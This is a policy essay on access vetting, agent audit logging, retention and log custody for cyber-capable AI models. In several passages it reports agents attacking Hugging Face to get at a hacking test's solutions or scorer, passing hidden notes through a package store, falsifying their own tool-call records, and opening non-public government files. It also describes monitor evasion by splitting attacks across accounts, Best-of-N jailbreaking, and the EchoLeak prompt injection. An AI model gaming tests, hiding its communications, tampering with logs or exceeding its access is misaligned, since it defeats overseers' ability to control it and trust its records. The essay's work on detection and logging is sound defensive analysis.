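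In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* asked customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work, but they can now usually limit the access to one project. There are also two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which is open only to organisations, is for simulated attacks and writing exploits. By the end of November, Blue users could use Astra's advanced cyber functions only if their organisation was also approved for Red.

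### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has had three tiers of access since October. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together. Members of Project Glasswing move into this top tier without new approval for the models they already use. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference.

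Individuals with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, and all three tiers include the Mythos models. The two volunteers behind the parcel add-on, who had little chance of an invitation to Glasswing, can now apply themselves.

The evidence that Anthropic wants for Red Team Access depends on the applicant:

| Applicant | Evidence about the applicant | Evidence of permission to test |
|---|---|---|
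| A company's own attack team | Proof of a security programme; the team's name, lead and size; certifications, public work or a redacted test report | Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance |
| A government attack team | The team's name, lead and size; certifications, public work or a redacted test report | The same confirmation |
| An established testing firm | One proof, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw | None listed |
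| A smaller testing firm | A year of business registration; public information about its services; two certified testers | Possibly a redacted statement of work from the past year, though a test report or client reference will do instead |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants must also attest to their own security measures, which for Red Team Access include background checks, company-controlled devices, phishing-resistant sign-in, and API keys replaced at least every seven days. Replacing keys often also makes the logs more trustworthy, because requests made with a stolen key are logged under the customer's name until the key is replaced.

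Anthropic gives more detail than OpenAI about why it might refuse an applicant. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists work that isn't defensive, an identity it can't confirm, and a legal environment that could force the organisation to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on. A developer that applies such criteria should record which one decided each case, so that outsiders can tell a security judgement from a commercial or political one.

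Enrolled customers must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Some customers have zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded them. Anthropic now admits, for internal use, those that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI handles ZDR separately, so Daybreak approval doesn't include it.

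### Permission to test a particular system

Ordinary penetration testers work under a narrower document. Before they start, someone with authority over the systems signs a statement of which ones they may attack and when. A shop's owner might let the testers attack the shop's test server from 4 to 8 May, exclude the payment provider, and give a phone number in case something breaks. If the testers' model probes the payment provider on 9 May, the document shows that neither the target nor the date was authorized. The document also protects the testers, who can use it to prove that an apparent break-in was authorized.

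Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks ordinary applicants, in its published requirements, to submit such a document for each target. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and leaves the customer responsible for staying within that limit. Anthropic comes closer with the confirmation in the table, but a team gives it once, when applying, for tests that it may not have planned yet. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test the relevant types of system, but this doesn't establish that they have permission to test a particular one, such as a specific power grid.

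Testing firms face a further difficulty because they work on other people's systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a firm offers to customers. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished work. OpenAI lets a firm test systems it doesn't own if it has permission, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. Its help page directs firms with outward-facing work to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* invites firms to register interest in a future phase of that programme, with no guarantee of a place. The four testers could therefore break OpenAI's terms by using Daybreak for the job, even with the shop owner's signed permission.

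Demanding the signed authorisation before every test would give a developer only a weak check. Letters are easy to forge, the developer's staff can't easily tell whether the person who signed controls the server, and clients may not want an AI company to know which of their systems are under test. At the start of each job, the user could instead enter the target, the dates and the name of the person who gave permission. This would take less work, since the developer wouldn't have to verify every entry. A monitor could compare the model's actions with the declared target, which would also catch a model that strays on its own, and a false entry would be evidence of intent. Without an entry, the developer's log may show an attack on an address but not whether its owner had agreed.

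### What users may do with the flaws they find

If the testers discover the missing check in the parcel add-on while working for one shop, they will tell the shop, which is paying them. OpenAI's addendum doesn't oblige them to tell the add-on's maintainers, whose other users have the same problem. It mentions responsible disclosure only in a list of permitted activities. Its ban on selling covers access to the model's capabilities but doesn't mention vulnerabilities found with the model's help. Selling the flaw to a sanctioned buyer or a known attacker would count as cyber abuse. Selling it to a broker who keeps it secret is less clear, since OpenAI could argue that the use wasn't defensive. Keeping the flaw secret breaks no express term. The Daybreak help pages don't address the question either.

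Anthropic's programme guide permits independent bug bounty research (finding flaws for rewards) and coordinated disclosure as internal uses, but doesn't require disclosure. The guide isn't the whole contract, because applicants accept further terms in Anthropic's verification portal. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* doesn't require users to disclose flaws either, because it applies to flaws that Anthropic itself discovers.

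Project Glasswing began with tighter limits on sharing, set by confidentiality protections in Anthropic's agreements with partners. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports criticism that these restrictions could leave smaller organisations exposed to attack. On 18 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it was relaxing them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, Reuters). Partners may now share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public.

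Anthropic and its critics explained the old restriction differently. A spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets. Computing reported that Anthropic had required participants to keep their discoveries confidential. The accounts are compatible, since a clause that partners requested can still bind them once it is in the contract, and the effect on a maintainer waiting to hear about a flaw was the same either way.

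Quartz (2026) reported that large banks with access were already passing findings to community and regional banks without it. The new rule still requires partners to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* takes to include reasonable time for repairs and limits on details that attackers could use. These norms don't set a fixed number of days, however. Sharing also remains optional, so a partner can repair a weakness in its own copy of a product without telling anyone.

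Developers could make disclosure a condition of access. It would benefit people who have no access, such as the customers of every other shop with the parcel add-on. However, maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down its reports in May, and a duty to report every suspected flaw would overwhelm them. Testers may also owe their clients confidentiality, and a government agency may want to keep a flaw for intelligence work. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. Users would have to report confirmed flaws in other people's software to the vendor or a coordinator, and keep a dated note of the reason whenever they didn't. Testing firms could write an exception for these reports into their contracts before a job begins. The developer couldn't check compliance without reading its customers' sessions closely, but it could ask for the note if an attacker later used the same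 flaw.

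## What to log and how long to keep it

An application form and a contract identify the customer behind an account. If that customer's model attacks somebody, investigators also need to know each step it took. This is harder to establish when the model works as an agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. The four testers might ask an agent in one sentence to examine a client's test shop, and the agent might take 500 steps before it reports back. A log of only the request and the report would leave out nearly all of the work.

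### Which fields to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) bases its list of records on the possible causes of an incident. An agent may do harm because of how its developer built it, because of the task, tools and information it received, or because it misread something or chose a bad action. Each explanation needs different evidence. One example in the paper is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories leave out the prompts and the model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or recognized them and followed them anyway.

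The table combines their list with fields from later work on agent logs.

| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Account and credential | User, key or sign-in, and access level on that day | Who was responsible, and what could they do? |
| Model version | Exact model, settings, and versions of the surrounding software | Which system acted, and can someone rerun it? |
| System instructions | The standing instructions that the model receives before any request | Did the model follow a bad instruction or break a good one? |
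| Prompts and answers | Full text, any outside material the model read, and its written reasoning | What did the user ask for, and did something else redirect the model? |
| Tool calls | The proposed action, its arguments, what ran, and the result | What did the agent change or learn? |
| Network destinations | Each address contacted and the amount of data sent and received | Whose systems did the agent reach? |
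| Approvals | Who approved, when, and the text they saw | Did a person authorise this action knowingly? |
| Safeguard decisions | The rule applied, the score and the outcome | Did a safeguard examine the action, and why did it allow it? |
| Time and links | Synchronised time, session number, previous event, and any agent that delegated the task | In what order did things happen, and who started them? |

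The tool-call entry should separate what the model proposed from what the computer ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for an agent's audit log, stores these in two fields, so a difference between them can reveal a fault or interference. The design also stores the approval prompt, which matters because a click on "allow" proves little if the prompt described the action wrongly. For safeguards, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the matching rule, the risk score and the approval status. If the log holds only the word "allowed", an investigator can't tell whether the safeguard classified the request as harmless or had no rule for it.

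Here is one entry for the testers' job (all of it invented):

```
event        142, after 141; session shop-test-0505
time         2027-05-05 09:14:07.312 UTC
account      testing firm, user 3; key ending 7f3c; penetration testing
model        version of 2027-04-18; system instructions no. 6
request      "Check that customers can see only their own orders."
proposed     open order page 10458, signed in as test customer A
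ran          same as proposed
result       page opened; order belongs to test customer B; text in file 142-r
destination  shop's test server; 1 kB sent, 4 kB received
approval     user 3, 09:02:31 UTC, "Read pages on the test server until 8 May"
safeguard    allowed; rule 12 (target matches declared target); score 0.04
```

An investigator can see from the log entry that the agent opened an invented customer's order on the permitted server within the permitted dates. If the request had gone to the shop's payment provider, the entry would show the breach and which rule had allowed it.

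The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why developers should keep a model's written reasoning. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used and matched them with its own platform logs. From these actions, it inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a hacking test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research and could read the agents' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face's logs were enough to establish what happened,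 but its account of why was less accurate. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence too. Ezell and colleagues point out that it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's actions.

No single party can record every field. If the testers run the agent on their own computer, the developer receives the prompts and whatever results the agent sends back, but doesn't see the connections the computer makes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work between developers and deployers, the organisations that put the agent into use. Developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning. Deployers configure it for their setting and protect the logs. If several agents cooperate, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the records consistent. Each external action also needs a number that appears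 in every party's logs, so that the logs can be matched afterwards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls this number a correlation identifier.

### Linking requests over time

Even a complete log entry may look harmless by itself. An attacker can split a task into small requests, each of which an ordinary programmer might make, and send them over several weeks or from several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They made common requests, for cover letters and answers to interview questions, and the developer could recognise the fraud only by comparing many conversations.

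Intruders have used the same approach in real attacks. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations and disguised the work as small defensive tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could make such connections while the requests were still arriving. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught attacks divided among several accounts only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The paper's monitor also scores each conversation, but then groups it with similar ones from other accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides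 whether they belong to one attack.

The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their monitor caught 65.8 percent of the attacks while refusing 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations. This was a modest improvement over the best standard monitor, which caught 55 percent at the same rate of false refusals. In a run with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, their monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. Its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a real service probably has much more of it. The researchers used a fairly weak model as the judge, so a stronger one might do better.

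A two-month exercise was more encouraging. Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor from 1,159 user IDs, and the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same trick when they switched accounts. A developer that deleted each conversation after scoring it would lose this advantage.

*Magnet* (2026) tracks one user's requests over time. For each session, the system records which capabilities on a list the user obtained, as a row of ones and zeros, and adds them to a running inventory. With a list of four capabilities, sessions of 1000, 0010 and 0001 would give an inventory of 1011. A capability stays in the inventory even if later sessions are harmless, whereas an average suspicion score would fall. *Magnet* tracks intent separately from capability, which would matter for vetted users, since a professional tester's honest work would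 quickly fill the inventory.

An inventory like this takes up far less space than transcripts and contains no customer code, so a developer could keep it much longer. But it depends on experts having listed the right capabilities in advance, and it starts again from zero if the user opens another account that the developer can't connect to the first.

Linking therefore depends on stable identifiers. Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymised user and session identifiers to protect privacy, but these must stay the same across sessions so that Monday's request can be connected with Friday's. Evidence linking separate accounts is usually indirect, such as a shared payment method, network address or unusual phrase. Two testers in the same office may share all three for innocent reasons, so a match justifies a closer look but not an automatic ban.

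### How much storage it takes

Storage is a weaker constraint on logging than it may seem. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 500 steps, and each step adds 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

1,000 × 500 × 5,000 = 2.5 billion tokens

At about 4 bytes per token, a rule of thumb for English text, 2.5 billion tokens take up 10 GB. If a system logged that much every day, a year of logs would take up 3.65 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

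The estimate assumes that the log stores each piece of text once. An agent usually rereads the earlier steps before it takes the next one, so a log that saved the model's complete input every time would contain the first step 500 times. The total would be about 250 times larger, or 2.5 TB, though somewhat smaller in practice because agents summarise old steps when the text gets too long. A developer can avoid this by storing each piece once and listing, for each step, which pieces the model saw. The estimate holds for text, but screenshots and downloaded files add to the volume.

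Reading the logs costs more than storing them. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were 5 million tokens, they would take up only 26 GB, but analysing them over six days used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which sometimes missed large amounts of data and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

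Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes another obstacle to reading logs, which is that commercial AI models may refuse to analyse them. The commercial models the company tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model with published weights on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. OpenAI's cyber safeguards also hindered METR's team until OpenAI turned them off. Anyone who may have to investigate an incident should therefore arrange in advance for a model that will read the logs.

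The stronger reason to delete logs is their sensitivity. Besides a client's code and unfixed flaws, a penetration tester's log may contain working passwords and customer records. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text. An investigator who already has the text can use the hash to confirm that it matches the original, but nobody can recover a long document from the hash alone. Hashing does little to hide short values, though, because someone who knows that an order number has five digits can hash all 100,000 possibilities and find the match.

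Hashes alone are a poor replacement for the contents of a high-risk session. A better approach is to replace passwords and keys with labels when writing the log, keep the full text for a limited period, and keep the bare record of accounts, times, actions and destinations for longer. Investigators will need the labels to tell which password or key the agent used.

### Working out a retention period

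A log is useful only if it still exists when somebody discovers the problem. The minimum retention period is therefore the delay between the event and its discovery, plus the time it takes to stop automatic deletion.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and the company learned of it in August, at least 44 days later. A rule that deleted logs after 30 days would have removed the record on 18 July, at least two weeks before OpenAI found out. This example is hypothetical and doesn't mean that OpenAI lost the log.

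The delay was longer in the Hugging Face incident. In OpenAI's timeline, agents first wrote an unexpected file to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, on 20 April. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, 90 days later. An internal team had noticed some of the activity around 26 May, 36 days after the first file. If logs had been deleted after 30 days, investigators starting from the July alert would have had records of the attack but no records of the earlier events that explain how the agents learned to communicate.

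Logs are still needed after an incident is discovered. METR studied agents that began running on 7 July, and received its most complete set of transcripts on its third visit, which started 39 days later, on 15 August. Without an order to preserve them, a 30-day retention rule would have deleted the oldest transcripts on 6 August. Whoever first suspects an incident should be able to stop deletion immediately, before anyone has established what happened.

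These delays are probably shorter than the typical ones, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that remains undiscovered. A 90-day period would have left no margin in OpenAI's case. Vulnerability disclosure also calls for a longer period, because Anthropic's convention allows up to about 135 days between report and publication. If somebody exploits the flaw in that time, the log will help show who knew about it. About 180 days would cover both cases with some margin. This figure is a judgement based on very few incidents, and a developer with data on its own delays should use that data instead.

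Ezell and colleagues favour a default retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer retention for riskier uses even before any incident. Penetration testing and exploit development clearly belong in the riskier group. Keeping 180 days of conversations from an ordinary user who asks for help with a spreadsheet would create a privacy risk with little benefit for security. A developer's standard rule, such as Anthropic's minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, is therefore a reasonable starting point for general use but too short for vetted cyber work. The law may also set a minimum.

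### How logging fails

A log can list every action without enough detail to show what happened. If an agent queried a shop's customer database, an entry that says only "database query" doesn't show whether it saw one address or ten thousand. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore measures both the share of important actions that appear in the log and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. Arguments and results are probably the most common omissions, because they are bulky and sensitive. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the minimum fields in AIMS, one specification for agent records, include the requested action but not details such as a message's recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent had sent a confidential file but not who received it.

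Shared credentials make it hard to attribute actions. At OpenAI, many research jobs used the same credential to reach the package store. The store's log would show the same name for all of them, so investigators have to identify the agent from other evidence. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July. Customers can cause the same problem if four testers share one key, so the developer should issue a key to each person and, ideally, each agent.

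When investigators combine logs from several computers, clocks that disagree can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the agent's log records a request at 09:14:07, and the shop's server, whose clock is five minutes slow, records its arrival at 09:09:08. The visit then seems to come before the request that caused it, and the shop might blame someone else. If the error is constant, investigators can correct it by comparing events that appear in both logs. Synchronising every machine to a common time source and recording times in UTC is better.

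Timestamps may also be missing. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. METR estimated the times itself and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

Logs can also miss a channel that nobody expected. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes records of whole runs, single model or tool calls, and messages between agents. OpenAI's agents communicated by leaving notes in the package store, so a log of the official messaging tool wouldn't have contained those notes. Investigators needed the store's contents as well as the transcripts.

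The most serious failure is a log that the agent can change. METR found that agents had falsified the record of some tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant attempts to edit saved logs afterwards, which METR also never saw succeed. For the transcripts METR examined, it is safer to conclude that an agent's record of its own tool calls is not sufficient proof of what ran.

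*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's cyber security centre has called for logs that agents can't tamper with. The component that writes the log should therefore run outside any environment the agent can control, and forward each entry immediately, as NIST already advises for ordinary logs. This would also help prevent gaps like those in the July transcripts, many of which lacked some activity because the agents' computing environments had restarted.

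A developer can test a log against a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the network gateway's list of connections. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends comparing them in both directions, since a connection without a log entry suggests that the log is missing an action, and a log entry without a connection suggests that the entry is false. METR did part of this when it picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. Because of gaps within the transcripts, it could see a little over 90 percent of the activity.

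## Who holds the logs and who may read them

In practice, whoever holds a log decides whether anyone else can read it. METR could check the agents' transcripts against their message board because OpenAI held both and gave the investigators access. If the agents had belonged to a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI would have had no transcripts to share.

The text of a session with a hosted model can be stored in one of three ways. The developer can keep it, the customer can keep it while the developer's software scans it for signs of misuse, or the developer can store it encrypted with a key that the customer controls.

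| | Developer holds the logs | Customer holds them, developer's software scans them | Developer stores them under the customer's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text? | Approved staff of the developer, usually after an alert | The customer's staff; the scanning software | The customer's staff; any software that may use the key |
| Who can delete it? | The developer, on its own schedule | The customer, though its contract may forbid it | The developer, by erasing the files; the customer, by destroying the key |
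| Who can investigate? | The developer, and anyone it lets in | The customer; the developer sees only an alert | The customer; the developer sees an alert, or more if its staff may use the key |
| Who can refuse? | The developer can refuse early deletion; the customer can only avoid the model | The customer can refuse to share the text; the developer can refuse further service | The customer can withdraw the key; the developer can refuse further service |

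### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, and began keeping all their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of misuse that isn't visible in single requests. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through.

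The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that these customers lost that protection for any traffic to the new models and couldn't opt out. They could keep zero retention in other workspaces by using older models there. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

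By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the cloud company holds the text instead of Anthropic.

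This is the best of the three arrangements for an investigator, because a reviewer can read a suspect's session without the suspect's help. Its weakness is that Anthropic keeps the record of its own employees' access. Eligible customers can add their own audit log, but other customers have to trust Anthropic's.

Customers objected quickly. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them because storage would violate privacy rules, including the EU's data protection regulation. The privacy claim overstates the law, which lets a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract. But customers also told Anthropic that if another company stored their data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update their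 agreements.

Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, cites an Anthropic report that forecast complaints from customers used to zero retention. In the report, Anthropic also forecast a risk to its business if competitors didn't follow, and OpenAI didn't.

### Leaving the logs with the customer

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across several requests without keeping the customer's text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the prompts and answers of a zero-data-retention customer stay on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they detect a risk, the customer gets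 a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't open the text even after a flag, but customers may choose to send it when they appeal.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has one exception, which comes from a legal duty to report. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as possible examples and has people review them, even for ZDR customers.

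On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which has a similar design. The text goes into a cloud storage account that the customer rents and controls with its own encryption keys and access rules. Software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software on the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans.

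When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the report contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team looks up those transcripts, judges them and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata, but can't open the transcripts. If the four testers used this system and their agent began probing a shop's payment provider, the testers would read the transcripts and Anthropic would learn that something in the testers' account looked like an attack.

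EFS changed who stores prompts and answers, but customers still have to keep them for 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where any AI service stores private data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with them. "Zero data retention" covers only part of this, because it describes what the developer keeps.

OpenAI's preview probably wasn't the only cause of Anthropic's change, though competition may have affected the timing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group of large banks and other critical companies had worked on the design with Anthropic for months. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its strongest general models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with ZDR. For almost twelve weeks, it therefore lacked the stored record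 for those customers that it had called necessary in June, though safeguards that check each request as it arrives stayed on. Either Anthropic thought established companies posed less risk than the June rule implied, or it accepted the risk to keep their business.

### What the companies have delivered

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had evaluated it in private tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) lists four ways to use it: Anthropic's own platform, its platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave that company's environment. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but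 customers pay the cloud company for storage.

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. It had promised a technical white paper for the same month, but a late-November news report on the rollout doesn't mention one, so it is unclear whether the paper has appeared. The paper matters more than it would for an ordinary product, because customers can't observe how software at OpenAI handles their text and need a technical description to check the company's claims against.

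Neither system produces a record that a court or an incident investigator would want. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made this point about OpenAI's preview in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He called it a way of detecting misuse while protecting privacy, and noted that OpenAI hadn't claimed it was a forensic record. He argued that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. He also contrasted OpenAI, which wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, with Anthropic, which wanted enough text to investigate. That difference between the companies ended about a week after his comments appeared.

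### Encrypted storage at the developer

OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text for the customer, encrypted with a key that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the key. This would suit a customer that doesn't want to run its own storage. The four testers, for example, may have no one to look after a cloud account.

Encryption doesn't stop a scan from reading the text, because the scanning software must decrypt it first. The protection depends on which programs and people may use the key. Anthropic already lets eligible organisations supply their own key for stored chats and files. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that Anthropic uses the key to encrypt the data, and that the customer's cloud provider logs every use. The customer gets a record of access that Anthropic doesn't write, and can make the text unreadable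 by disabling the key. Anthropic can still decrypt the text as long as the key works. OpenAI promises more with its option, under which only automated systems would read the text.

Customers need a way to verify such a promise. One method is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in an isolated area that the computer's operator can't inspect. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the program it has loaded. The customer compares this hash with that of the approved program and releases the key only if they match. If an employee added a line that copied the text elsewhere, the hash would differ and the customer's system would withhold the key.

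OpenAI is testing the same idea for the model itself. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a few customers. Prompts and answers would stay hidden from OpenAI even while the model processes them. At present, a developer briefly handles its ZDR customers' text in readable form. Private Inference would remove this last opportunity to read the text, so any safeguard would have to run inside the isolated area.

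Investigations get harder as a result. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Each new version of the scanner has a new hash, so somebody has to check what changed before customers approve it. After an incident, nobody can add a way to read the text without breaking the privacy guarantee.

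### The case for privacy

Some customers have to limit who reads their data. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, a drug company's may contain safety reports about patients, and a bank's may reveal an unannounced merger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that regulated firms mostly accepted human review but wanted their own staff to do it, because their staff already had the training and clearance. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have opened a privileged document because a classifier had misclassified it.

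Storing logs with the developer also makes a breach more damaging. The developer would hold the last 30 days of text from every customer using its strongest models. An intruder would reach all of it, including the unfixed flaws recorded in penetration testers' logs. If each customer kept its own logs, the same effort would expose only one customer's logs.

The strongest objection to customer custody is that many customers are easier to break into than the developer. A large bank can probably protect a storage account as well as Anthropic can, but a four-person testing firm probably can't. Customer custody lowers the risk of one enormous breach but may raise the number of small ones. That is a good tradeoff for most data, but a doubtful one for a small firm's list of unfixed flaws.

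Courts can also override a developer's promise to delete text. In May 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The users weren't parties to the suit. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until late September, and it later had to produce 20 million chats in the suit, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. The preservation order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

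If customers held the text themselves, a judge could still order them to preserve and produce it. But they would know about the order and could contest it, whereas ChatGPT users in 2025 depended on OpenAI to object for them.

Forrester raised a different worry, that 30-day retention could give the government a view of customers' data. It noted that the June executive order on frontier models uses the same period. The match is weak evidence, because that order concerns early access to models, not to customers' prompts. The government could more realistically get the data by subpoena, which works for any retention period.

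### The case for monitoring over time

The case for keeping text rests on attacks spread over many sessions. In September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Keeping text also helps detect stolen keys. A thief using a bank's key may send requests that each look normal, so that only a change in the pattern, such as sudden requests for exploit code, reveals the theft. The bank wants to know about the theft at least as much as the developer does.

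Privacy advocates can reply that detection doesn't require the developer's staff to hold or read anything, which is largely right. EFS and Private Safety Processing are both attempts to show this. Gogia objects that a system can't recognise behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time, so somebody has to keep the text or a summary of it. The arrangements differ in who keeps it.

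It is harder to say how long logs must be kept. Help Net Security observed that Anthropic had argued for a "meaningful period" without showing that 30 days was the right one, and hadn't disclosed the length of the rolling window that EFS scans. An attacker who knew the window could leave longer gaps between the steps of an attack. Thirty days can also be too short for an investigation, as the OpenAI incidents showed. An advantage of customer custody is that a company paying for its own storage can keep logs for 180 days without anyone else having to trust the developer for that long.

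Storing each customer's text separately may make it harder to detect attacks spread over several customers. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested grouped similar conversations from different accounts. With separate storage, the scanner needs some way to compare conversations across customers, such as sending summaries to a central system. In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but doesn't specify whether that includes accounts of different customers.

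### When the suspect holds the evidence

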